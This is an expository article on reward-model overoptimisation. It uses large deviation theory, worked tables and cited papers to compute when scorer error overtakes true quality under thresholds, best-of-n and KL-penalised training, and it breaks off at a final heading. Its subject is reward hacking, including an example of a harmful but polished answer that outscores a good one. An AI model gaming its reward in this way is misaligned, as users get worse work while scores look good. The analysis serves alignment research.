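# When Reward-Model Error Overtakes True Quality as the Source of High Proxy Reward

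## Two ways to a high score, and what each costs

Reward-model overoptimisation is a failure in which an AI system's scores from an automatic scorer keep rising while the quality of its work stops improving or declines. It is best known from the training of language models. Developers cannot have people judge every response, so they build a scorer, called the reward model, from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. They then train the system to produce responses that score well, or select high-scoring responses from several drafts. The score is only a proxy for quality, and sometimes it is wrong. The failure is an example of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it has become a target.

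According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high proxy reward goes together with genuine quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs.

A response can therefore score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more likely explanation depends on how strong the optimisation is and on how rare good responses and large scoring errors were before it began. If we know how rare each was, we can calculate the level of optimisation at which error becomes the more likely explanation.

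### Quality plus error

The calculation starts from the reference policy, π0, which is the model before optimisation. (A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability.) Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the score of a response into two parts:

U = V + X

U is the proxy reward, V is the true quality and X is the error. All three vary from response to response, and π0 determines their probabilities.

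Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response gets a high U from the reward model through quality, because it describes a method that works. Another gets the same U through error. It recommends boiling the jumper, which would ruin it, but the advice is long, courteous and neatly numbered, and the reward model learned from raters who liked answers in that style.

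Reward-model error does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true reward. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so picking the top-scoring response never systematically lowers quality. The harm depends on whether the error is larger on some responses than on others, and on how probable those responses are.

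### The cost of a rare value

Large deviation theory is the branch of probability that deals with very unlikely events. *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007) explains its central tool with a fair coin. Toss the coin N times. For large N, the probability that a fraction h of the tosses come up heads is roughly exp(−N ω(h)), where

ω(h) = log 2 + h log h + (1 − h) log(1 − h).

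The function ω is a rate function. It is zero at h = 0.5, the typical outcome, and grows as h moves away from it. For 25% heads it is about 0.13, so the estimated probability of 25 heads in 100 tosses is exp(−13.1), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The exact probability is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly eleven times smaller, because the estimate leaves out a prefactor. The prefactor changes only as a power of N, while the exponential falls much faster, so for very large N the prefactor hardly affects the exponent.

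The example also makes plain that a large-deviation statement needs something that grows. For the coin it is the number of tosses. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use the length of the response, and their formal definition concerns the limit of (1/m) log P for sequences of m tokens. When the object is the score of a single response, the growing quantity is the score threshold itself. The notation is then

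P(V ≥ v) ≈ exp(−I_V(v)),

with I_X and I_U for the error and the proxy reward. The value of I is a cost in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms. An event with probability one in a hundred costs 4.6 nats, and one with probability one in a million costs 13.8. "Cost" in this sense has nothing to do with money or computing time. It is improbability under π0, and a leading-order result is one that compares these exponents and drops the prefactors.

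How quickly I_X(x) = −log P(X > x) rises with x depends on the tail of the distribution. Kwa and colleagues call a variable heavy-tailed if e^(sx) P(X > x) tends to infinity for every s > 0, which means the tail falls more slowly than every exponential. I_X(x) then eventually drops below any upward-sloping straight line. Power laws have this property, and so does exp(−√x). Under a power law, I_X(x) rises no more between errors of 100 and 1,000 than between errors of 10 and 100. A normal distribution is light-tailed, with I_X(x) proportional to x², so doubling the error quadruples I_X(x). The exponential distribution, for which I_X(x) rises linearly, is the borderline case and counts as light-tailed.

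A reward model that accepts a limited number of tokens has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well.

### The cheapest split

Now take a high target t for the proxy reward and assume that V and X are independent. A response can reach t with any division of the total: quality v and error t − v. Independent probabilities multiply, so costs add, and a particular division costs I_V(v) + I_X(t − v). The probability of reaching t is a sum over all divisions, but the cheapest one swamps the rest. If one division costs 10 nats and another 20, the cheaper is 22,000 times as probable. To leading order, then,

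I_U(t) = min over v of [ I_V(v) + I_X(t − v) ].

This is a case of the contraction principle, by which the most probable way of obtaining a result determines the result's probability (*The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences*, 2025). Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017) carry out the calculation for sums of independent variables, including the prefactor, in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums*.

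The curvature of the rate functions determines whether a high U most likely comes from both V and X or almost entirely from one of them. The table shows how improbable U = 16 is when V and X have the same rate function and a typical value of zero.

| Rate function | All 16 from one variable | 8 from each |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 (as for a normal distribution) | 128 nats | 64 nats |
| x (exponential) | 16 nats | 16 nats |
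| √x (heavy-tailed) | 4 nats | 5.7 nats |

With a convex rate, each further unit of V or X lowers the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a high total is most likely to come from some of each. The most likely split is where one more unit of quality lowers the probability by the same factor as one more unit of error, I_V′(v) = I_X′(t − v). Asmussen and colleagues state the same condition as a match between the two hazard rates. The split can be very uneven. If one variable has a tail like exp(−x³) and the other a tail like exp(−x²), their formula gives the first only about √(2t/3) of a total t, and nearly all of the total comes from the second.

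When the rates are concave, each further unit of error adds less to the total rate than the last, and the same holds for quality. The minimum therefore lies at one end, where either quality V or error X alone produces the high score. The smaller of I_V(t) and I_X(t) determines which, and the crossover threshold t× is the value of t at which I_X(t) falls below I_V(t). Kwa and colleagues' theorems on heavy-tailed error start from a version of this comparison.

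Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, proves the pattern for two independent non-negative variables with the same smooth density, given that their sum is exactly d. Under a further technical condition, as d grows, each variable contributes half the sum if the logarithm of the density is eventually concave. If it is eventually convex, one variable supplies practically the whole sum, and either is equally likely to do so. For exponential variables, every division is equally likely. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) gives the textbook names for the two extremes, the "conspiracy principle" for many moderate contributions and the "catastrophe principle" for a single huge one.

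Light tails usually produce a compromise and heavy tails an extreme, but Lehtomaa shows that a light-tailed distribution can also have the one-big-jump behaviour. A density proportional to exp(−x − √x), though not his own example, is easy to check against his conditions. It falls faster than an exponential, yet its rate function x + √x is concave. The curvature of the rate function determines which behaviour occurs.

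### What a rare event looks like once it has happened

The Gibbs conditioning principle, from statistical mechanics, is that when a rare event occurs, it almost certainly occurs in the least unlikely way. *A General Conditional Large Deviation Principle* (2021) gives a precise version, using a rate I(x) that is higher for less likely outcomes. If we consider only outcomes in a set B, the new rate of an outcome x is I(x) minus the lowest rate in B. The outcomes with the lowest original rate now have a rate of zero, which makes them typical, and the other outcomes are rarer the higher their new rate is.

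In the last row of the table, an even split at U = 16 requires only 1.7 nats more than the most probable route, so mixed cases are still fairly common. At U = 1,600, the one-sided routes require 40 nats and the even split requires 56.6. This difference of 16.6 nats makes an even split less probable than a one-sided route by a factor of about 16 million.

The classical form of the principle describes batches of many independent values from a distribution P, selected because their average is at least α, where α is greater than the mean of P. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states as a theorem that, in the limit of large batches, a single value from a selected batch follows a distribution proportional to P(x) e^(λx), with λ chosen so that the mean is α. This exponential reweighting is called tilting. It makes an event that was rare under P typical, and *The large deviation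 approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) uses this to calculate the probabilities of rare events. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) points out that the standard form assumes light tails, since otherwise the average of e^(λx) can be infinite.

### Three ways to push on a score

The simplest kind of optimisation keeps only the outputs with U ≥ t. Kwa and colleagues suggest it as a model of an agent that takes a random acceptable action. The threshold t sets the strength of the optimisation.

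Best-of-n is the version developers use in practice. They draw n responses from π0 and keep the one with the highest U. The strength is n, or log n. The winner's score is typically near the score that a fraction 1/n of all responses exceed, so log n corresponds to I_U(t).

The third kind is training with a penalty for moving away from π0. The measure of movement is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the responses y of the new policy π. Training aims to maximise the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, set out why the best policy has a closed form. Define the tilted policy

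π_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(λ U(y)) / Z, with λ = 1/β,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and vanishes only when π and π_λ coincide. So the tilted policy is the unique optimum. The argument needs a finite Z, which heavy-tailed scores can deny it.

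Thresholds, sample counts and tilts are in different units, and researchers usually compare methods by KL divergence. For a threshold the divergence is exactly −log P(U ≥ t), because the probability of every surviving response rises by the same factor. Keeping the top thousandth of all responses therefore costs 6.91 nats. For best-of-n with continuous scores, rank each response by the share u of π0's output that it beats. Before selection u is uniform between 0 and 1, and afterwards it has density n u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

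KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. For a tilted policy the divergence is λ times the new mean of U, minus log Z, and so depends on the whole distribution of scores.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best-of-n formula for divergence, which the literature often treated as exact for language models, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the policy's true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, which it would reach by always giving the better output. The formula is accurate when every response has a probability of at most δ and n²δ is far below one, because the same response is then seldom drawn twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large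 Language Models* (2024) derives matching bounds for other measures of divergence.

Two methods with the same KL divergence can produce different mixtures of quality and error. Yang and colleagues prove that, for long sequences, best-of-n with n = exp(Δ) comes close to the tilted policy of divergence Δ. But they assume that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens, and a rare response with an extreme score can make the approximation fail.

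### The smallest crossover

The simplest case has one genuine response, a, and one exploiting response, b. The exploit is rarer under π0 but has the higher score. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, compare two responses under the tilted policy. The constant Z cancels, and in the present notation their formula reads

log(π_λ(b)/π_λ(a)) = log(π0(b)/π0(a)) + λ (U_b − U_a).

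The first term on the right is the exploit's initial handicap, a negative number. The second is its score advantage multiplied by the tilt. Setting the sum to zero gives the crossover:

λ× = log(π0(a)/π0(b)) / (U_b − U_a).

Suppose that before optimization the genuine response has probability 10⁻² and the exploit has probability 10⁻⁶, and that they score 4 and 7. The exploit's handicap is log 10,000 = 9.21 nats and its score advantage is 3, so the two responses become equally probable at λ× = 9.21/3, or about 3.07, which corresponds to a penalty weight β of about 0.33. The changeover is abrupt. At λ = 2 the genuine response is still 25 times as probable as the exploit, but at λ = 4 the exploit is 16 times as probable as the genuine response.

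This crossover is exact because it compares two fixed probabilities without taking a limit, so there is no prefactor to neglect. The same arithmetic shows how much prefactors can matter elsewhere. If there were a hundred different exploits, each as rare and as high-scoring as b, together they would start with a handicap of only 4.61 nats, and λ× would halve to 1.54. A leading-order comparison would drop this factor of one hundred, which is harmless when the quantities being compared run to hundreds of nats but seriously misleading when they are around ten.

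If the exploit's score is no higher than that of the genuine response, no positive tilt makes the exploit more likely relative to that response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) attributes reward hacking to one kind of error, in which a poor output gets a higher proxy reward than the truly best output. It also warns of a milder error, in which a poor output with a middling score can delay training by policy gradients, the usual step-by-step method, because the policy stalls near that output along the way. The tilted policy does not reveal this delay because the closed form describes only where ideal training ends.

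*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a version with three responses. Under π0, two ordinary responses have probability 0.49 each and a third has 0.02. The third gets the highest reward, mainly from a spurious component of the score. Because it is rare, reward and true acceptability are still positively correlated under π0, so a developer who checked that correlation would not notice a problem. The third response's log-probability is only log(0.49/0.02) = 3.2 nats below that of each ordinary response, so a score gap of 1 would put the crossover at λ = 3.2.

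Best-of-n behaves differently on the same two responses because it uses only the ranking, so it makes no difference whether the exploit scores 7 or 70. If all other responses score below 4, the exploit starts to win more often than the other response at about n = 693,000, where it has an even chance of appearing in the sample.

### Three meanings of "takes over"

People say that error "takes over" in at least three senses: error supplies more of the score than quality does, the error route has become the more probable one (the crossover), or true quality has started to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the strength at which this decline begins the "hacking threshold". It is also called the quality peak.

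A small extension of the two-response case separates them. The genuine response has V = 4 and X = 0, the exploit has V = 0 and X = 7, and every other response has V = X = 0. The values below are calculated from the tilted policy and are exact up to rounding.

| Tilt λ | Probability of a | Probability of b | Mean quality | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.1% | 1.42 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 93% | 4% | 3.73 | 0.26 |
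| 2.88 | 64% | 36% | 2.55 | 2.53 |
| 3.07 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 6% | 94% | 0.23 | 6.59 |

Mean quality peaks at λ = 2.01, when the exploit makes up one response in 25. By then almost no ordinary responses remain, so as the exploit becomes more common, the genuine response becomes less common. Error begins to supply more than half of the mean score at λ = 2.88, and the exploit becomes as common as the genuine response at λ = 3.07. The quality peak is at a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats, and this crossover is at about 8.5 nats. A developer who stopped at the crossover would have lost nearly half of the peak quality.

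In other cases, these events happen in a different order, or some never happen. If a scorer adds 100 to every true reward, error makes up most of the score from the start, but quality never falls. Independent light-tailed error can also make up more of the score than quality does while quality keeps rising. An imperfect proxy doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall, either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking* proves, under stated conditions, that true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation grows stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists the possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

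## Gaussian and other light-tailed error: quality keeps rising

Suppose that quality and error are independent and that both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. Their rate functions, v²/(2σ_V²) and x²/(2σ_X²), are convex, so the most probable way to reach a proxy reward of t combines some quality with some error. At the best split the marginal costs are equal, v/σ_V² = (t − v)/σ_X², and solving for v gives

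E[V | U = t] = t · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

The rate functions give only the most probable value of V. But among responses with U = t, V is still normally distributed, so its most probable value is also its mean and the formula is exact.

The fraction on the right does not contain t, so error never overtakes quality as the score rises. If σ_V = 2 and σ_X = 1, quality makes up 80% of a high score on average, whether the score is 5 or 50. If the error has the larger variance, it makes up more than half of the score from the start, and its share never grows.

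Mean quality is also the same fraction of mean proxy reward under thresholds, best-of-n and tilting, because all three change a response's probability only according to its U. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with these two standard deviations and up to 65,536 samples. With normal error, quality rose over the whole range. By the formula, the winner's average score at n = 65,536 is about 9.6, of which 7.7 is quality.

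The formula is a standard fact about normal distributions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) appears to be the first paper to state it for reward-model overoptimisation, as the "regressional Goodhart" identity. A high score is partly luck, so the response is on average less good than its score suggests. Their version allows non-zero means, and it also covers normally distributed quality with an error that stays within a small distance δ of its mean. The formula is then approximate, and the remainder shrinks faster than the error variance as δ goes to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that if the regressional effect were the only problem, quality would always rise with proxy reward. In their experiments quality rose and then fell, so there had to be another cause.

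A developer might check a reward model by testing whether U and V are still correlated among the highest-scoring responses. With normal error, this check gives a false alarm, because the correlation fades while average quality keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation within the top fraction α of scores goes to zero as α shrinks, though very slowly, roughly as σ_V/(σ_X √(2 log(1/α))). For σ_V = 2 and σ_X = 1, the exact correlation is 0.89 over all responses, 0.46 in the top thousandth and 0.35 in the top millionth. It falls because the top scores lie close together, while the quality at any given score varies as much as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of vanishing correlation and rising quality "benign".

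### Correlated quality and error

Now let V and X have a correlation ρ and remain jointly normal. The mean of V given U = t is still proportional to t, and the slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U:

slope = (σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_X) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2ρσ_Vσ_X).

Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same slope for large thresholds, assuming that quality has a larger variance than error. That assumption rules out the worst case, in which the slope is negative. The table applies the formula to a response with U = 10.

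| σ_V | σ_X | ρ | Slope | Mean quality | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.8 | 1.33 | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.07 | −0.7 | 10.7 |

A negative correlation between quality and error helps when quality varies more than error. The reward model then underrates good responses, so a response that scores 10 is usually better than its score. When error varies more, high scores come mostly from error, and the negative correlation means that high error tends to come with low quality.

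The slope is negative when ρ < −σ_V/σ_X, which is possible only if σ_X is larger than σ_V. Quality then falls from the first step of optimisation, and there is again no crossover because the shares are constant. The slope has the same sign as the correlation between U and V under π0, so a developer could detect this before optimising, using a sample of ordinary responses with reliable quality ratings.

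*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a Gaussian model of best-of-n in which each response is a vector of features. The true reward depends only on features in a low-dimensional subspace. The learned reward matches the true reward in that subspace but can differ arbitrarily in the perpendicular directions. This resembles Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are orthogonal to human preferences, so that high-scoring responses are no worse.

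Error and true quality can be correlated even when their directions are perpendicular. Suppose true quality depends only on accuracy, and the reward model also gives credit for length. These are separate features, but if longer responses from π0 tend to be less accurate, the error is negatively correlated with quality. For linear rewards, the covariance is wᵀΣe, where w holds the weights of the true reward, e holds those of the error, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features under π0. This can be far from zero even when w and e are perpendicular.

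### Error with a slower-growing cost

Constant shares are a special feature of the normal case. In a constructed example with I_V(v) = v²/2 and I_X(x) = x^(3/2), both rates are convex, but large errors become improbable more slowly than high quality does. Setting the two derivatives equal now gives v = 1.5√x, so quality grows only with the square root of the error.

| Score U | Quality | Error | Quality's share | Cost in nats | Quality from a perfect scorer at the same cost |
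|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 37.5% | 22.7 | 6.7 |
| 27 | 6.75 | 20.25 | 25% | 113.9 | 15.1 |

Beyond t = 4.5, error supplies more than half of the score, and its share approaches 100% as t increases. Quality still grows without limit, roughly as 1.5√t. A developer who plotted U and V together would see a widening gap and might take it for a sign of harm, but stopping there would give up further gains in quality. Error does make optimization less efficient. In best-of-n, quality grows only like the cube root of log n, whereas with a perfect scorer it would grow like the square root of log n.

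To leading order, a negative log-probability of 5.9 nats corresponds to n of about 370. But if V is standard normal and X has a density proportional to exp(−|x|^1.5), numerical integration gives a probability of about 1 in 1,900 that a response scores above 4.5.

The trend in quality does not change at t = 4, even though that is where reaching t through error alone starts to take fewer nats than reaching it through quality alone. Each takes 8 nats at t = 4, but the best mixture of the two takes only 4.8, so hardly any high-scoring responses get there through error or quality alone.

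### Why convex rates protect quality

A theorem Bradley Efron proved in 1965 explains why quality never falls in these independent examples. It applies to log-concave variables, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as normal, exponential and uniform variables. *Upper bounds on the fluctuations* (2023) states the theorem for two independent log-concave variables and any function that never decreases in either of them. The function's expected value, given the sum of the two variables, never falls as the sum rises. When the function is V, this means E[V | U = t] never falls as t rises.

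Log-concave error is enough for this, and quality need not be log-concave, as *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) notes. Moving from responses with score t to responses with a higher score t′ multiplies the relative frequency of quality v by f_X(t′ − v)/f_X(t − v), where f_X is the density of the error. If log f_X is concave, this ratio never decreases as v increases, so the distribution of quality shifts upwards at the higher score.

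The result holds at every selection strength. It also extends from exact scores to thresholds and best-of-n, because stronger selection by either method moves the selected responses towards higher U. The result does not guarantee that quality grows without limit.

### Very high thresholds

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues supplies that guarantee under a different condition. Let V and X be independent, and let V have a finite mean and no upper bound. If

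P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞,

then E[V | U > t] tends to infinity. The condition means that each further unit of error eventually becomes almost impossible to get. Normal error satisfies it: Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, observe that fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations are also above five. Exponential error does not, because the ratio is the same at every t.

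The proof compares responses whose quality is below some level c with those whose quality is above c + 1. To pass the threshold, the first group needs at least one more unit of error than the second. As t rises, that extra unit becomes so unlikely that the ratio of the first group to the second among passing responses falls to zero, however common the first group was under π0. Since c can be any number, mean quality rises without limit. The argument first appeared in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical sequel to the same post, as a generalisation of a consequence of Gao and colleagues' identity. The sequel also proves that if error and quality are independent, selecting responses with U above a threshold never reduces mean quality below its level under π0.

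Theorem 6 covers only the limit, so mean quality can still collapse at intermediate thresholds. For example, let V be standard normal and let X be 10 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Mean quality is 2.27 among responses with U ≥ 2. It is almost zero among those with U ≥ 5, because nearly all of them have the error of 10 and would pass at any ordinary level of quality. It rises to 3.28 among those with U ≥ 13, because even a response with the full error needs a V of at least 3. This error is bounded but not log-concave, so Efron's theorem does not rule out the dip.

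### The KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty avoids this dip, at least in its ideal form. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(λU), and exp(λU) = exp(λV) · exp(λX). If V and X are independent under π0, their joint density under the tilted policy is therefore proportional to

f_V(v) e^(λv) · f_X(x) e^(λx).

The tilted distribution is again a product of a quality factor and an error factor, so quality and error remain independent and the tilt acts on each separately. The derivative of mean quality with respect to λ is the variance of V under the tilted policy. Variance is never negative, so mean quality never falls as λ rises, for any error distribution that allows a tilted optimum.

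In the example with the rare error of 10, mean quality equals λ at every tilt. Responses with the error become the majority around λ = 0.69, but mean quality keeps rising at the same rate. A threshold at 5 accepts nearly every response with the error, whereas the tilt still gives more weight to the better ones among them.

For independent normal variables, mean quality under the tilt is λσ_V², so at a fixed λ it does not depend on the error. The error does increase the KL divergence from π0, which is λ²σ_V²/2 + λ²σ_X²/2. If the two variances are equal, half of that divergence comes from the error. A noisier reward model therefore yields less quality at a fixed divergence.

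Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues is the counterpart of Theorem 6 for this kind of training. It states that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution, then mean quality under the optimal policy tends to infinity as the penalty weight β goes to zero. The last step of the printed proof appears to assume the divergence it is meant to prove. The product form gives a direct argument. Raising λ multiplies the odds of quality below c against quality above c + 1 by at most e^(−λ), so the probability of quality below c goes to zero for every c as λ grows.

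The theorem also needs a stronger condition than light tails, because exponential tails count as light. If X is exponential with mean 1, the average of e^(λX) is 1/(1 − λ) for λ below 1 and infinite for λ of 1 or more. For any β of 1 or less, the training objective then has no finite maximum and no optimal policy exists, so β cannot go to zero as the theorem requires. The theorem is sound if E[e^(λU)] is finite for every λ, which requires both tails to be lighter than every exponential.

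With standard normal quality and this exponential error, mean quality is λ and mean error is 1/(1 − λ). Mean error is 2 at λ = 0.5, 10 at λ = 0.9, and 100 at λ = 0.99. As λ approaches 1, mean proxy reward grows without limit while mean quality approaches 1.

Selecting responses above a proxy-reward threshold leads to the same ceiling on mean quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the case where error is exponential and quality is uniform between 0 and 1. With a mean error of 1, their formula gives a mean quality of 0.58 at a threshold of 1, compared with 0.5 before selection. That threshold still lets through 63% of responses, and raising it further doesn't change mean quality.

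Both theorems, like the product form, assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is not true of real reward models. If the variance of the error changes with quality, quality can return to its unoptimised mean even when the error is normally distributed.

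## A rare exploit with an exponential payoff

Exponential error puts a ceiling on mean quality, and a rare error of fixed size makes quality dip and then recover. An error that is both rare and exponential does more damage. Quality climbs far above the ceiling under selection, then falls back to it and stays there.

Suppose a reward model gives extra credit for every source a response cites, and one response in 10,000 gets stuck in a loop, citing the same source repeatedly. If the loop is equally likely to stop after each repetition, lists become rarer by the same factor with each added repetition, so the extra credit has roughly an exponential distribution. For simplicity, assume the loop doesn't change true quality. An exploit that also lowered quality would make true quality fall further.

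In this constructed model, V is standard normal and independent of X. With probability ε, an exploit occurs and X is exponential with mean s, so the exploit's payoff exceeds x with probability e^(−x/s). Otherwise, X is zero. The formulas are calculated directly from the model, not taken from the literature.

### The cost of each route

Reaching a score of t through quality alone costs t²/2 nats. The error route costs log(1/ε) nats before the exploit has added anything to the score. Quality and payoff then share the total, and the cheapest split minimises v²/2 + (t − v)/s. One more unit of quality costs v and one more unit of payoff always costs 1/s, so the best split has v = 1/s for every t above 1/s. The error route therefore costs

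log(1/ε) + t/s − 1/(2s²).

*The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* contains nearly the same calculation. It adds a small exponential variable to an average of normal ones and finds a rate function of t²/2 up to t = 1 and t − 1/2 beyond. The rate function here is the same when s = 1 and every response is an exploit. Making the exploit rare adds log(1/ε) to the error route's rate function at every t. The same review shows that the rate function of a mixture is the smaller of its components' rate functions, so I_U(t) is the smaller of the two routes' rate functions at t.

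The costs are equal when (t − 1/s)²/2 = log(1/ε), which gives the crossover threshold:

t× = 1/s + √(2 log(1/ε)).

To convert this into a number of samples, Levien and GrandPre (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data*, use a standard result: the largest of n standard normal values grows like √(2 log n). Until exploits take over, the best-of-n winner therefore scores about √(2 log n), and it reaches t× at

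n× = exp(t×²/2).

| ε | s | t× | n× | Quality after the crossover (1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 5.29 | about 1.2 million | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 4.79 | about 97,000 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 4.39 | about 15,000 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 1 | 4.03 | about 3,400 | 1 |

Just below t×, a high-scoring response most likely gets its whole score from quality, so V is about t×. Just above t×, the most likely response is an exploit with V of about 1/s. In the first row, selected quality drops from about 5.3 to 1 at the crossover, while the proxy reward rises continuously. Every later gain in the score comes from error, because the most likely split between quality and error keeps quality at 1/s however high t is. Independent Laplace error, which has exponential tails on both sides, produces the same plateau without the high peak before it.

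The earlier guarantees do not apply here. An exponential payoff does not meet the condition of Kwa and colleagues' theorem about very high thresholds. Efron's theorem requires the error to be log-concave, and an error that is usually zero and occasionally large is not log-concave.

Larger payoffs bring the crossover forward only up to a point. Expanding the square gives

log n× = log(1/ε) + √(2 log(1/ε))/s + 1/(2s²),

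and the last two terms vanish as s grows, so n× tends to 1/ε. Once payoffs are much larger than ordinary differences in quality, nearly any exploit in the sample wins, and a developer needs about 1/ε draws to get one. With ε = 10⁻⁴, a mean payoff of 100 puts n× at about 10,400, and no mean payoff, however large, can bring it below 10,000.

### What the prefactors do

The crossovers in the table are based on exponents only. For the first row, the exact tail probabilities of the two routes are equal at t = 4.66, well below the table's 5.29. The main reason is the prefactor of the normal tail. For large t, P(V > t) is close to exp(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)), which at t = 5.29 is about one-fourteenth of exp(−t²/2). The error route's exact probability differs from the exponential formula by a factor very close to one, so leaving out prefactors makes the quality route look more likely than it is.

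The next table gives exact values for ε = 10⁻⁴ and s = 1, when a developer keeps every response with U ≥ t.

| Threshold t | Responses that pass | Exploits among them | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 0.6% | 3.27 |
| 4 | 1 in 29,000 | 9% | 3.94 |
| 4.66 | 1 in 320,000 | 50% | 2.93 |
| 5 | 1 in 720,000 | 79% | 1.86 |
| 5.29 | 1 in 1.1 million | 93% | 1.30 |
| 6 | 1 in 2.4 million | 99.8% | 1.01 |

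At the leading-order crossover, exploits already make up 93% of the passing responses. Mean quality peaks near t = 4, when exploits make up only 9%, because each exploit that replaces a genuine response lowers quality by about three units. A developer who used the leading-order value to decide when to stop would continue through most of the decline in quality.

In best-of-n sampling, the winner has a 50% chance of being an exploit when n is about 460,000, based on numerical integration. The formula for n× gives 1.2 million, which is 2.6 times as large. The error in t× is only 0.63, but n× depends exponentially on the square of t×.

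The drop becomes a true jump only in a limit. One way to take this limit is to multiply t and 1/s by a factor k and log(1/ε) by k², which multiplies every cost by k². Setting k = 2 in the first row, for example, gives ε = 10⁻¹⁶ and s = 0.5. The crossover is then 10.58 by the formula and 10.20 by the exact tails, so the discrepancy shrinks from 13% to 4%.

### The same exploit under a KL penalty

Tilting acts on independent quality and error separately, so V becomes normal with mean λ and variance 1, whatever ε and s are. The average of e^(λX) over the exploits is 1/(1 − λs), so the probability that the tilted policy produces an exploit is

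ε / [ε + (1 − ε)(1 − λs)].

As with plain exponential error, there is no optimal policy once λ reaches 1/s, so mean quality rises towards 1/s and never drops. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and s = 1:

| Tilt λ | Mean quality | Exploits | Mean error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0004 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 9% | 91 | 91 |
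| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

There is still a crossover where exploits begin to outnumber other responses, at λ× ≈ (1 − ε)/s, just below the limit. It does not affect quality, because exploits and ordinary responses have the same distribution of V under the tilted policy. It is also impractical to reach, since it requires a divergence of 5,000 nats.

The two-response crossover formula from Li and Liu also explains why λ has an upper limit of 1/s. Here, each additional unit of payoff gives an exploit a handicap of 1/s and a score advantage of 1. Larger payoffs are therefore less probable than smaller ones until λ passes 1/s, after which they are more probable, however large they get.

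A tilted policy has the highest mean proxy reward possible at its divergence, but its mean quality can be much lower than that of best-of-n. Best-of-29,000 has a divergence of about 9.3 nats. Its winner has a mean quality of about 3.9 and is an exploit about 8% of the time. A tilted policy with the same divergence has λ = 0.9967 and a mean quality of just under 1, about a quarter as high. Only 3% of its responses are exploits, but their average payoff is about 300, which raises its mean proxy reward to 9.8, compared with about 4.2 for best-of-n.

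### Why selection and tilting disagree

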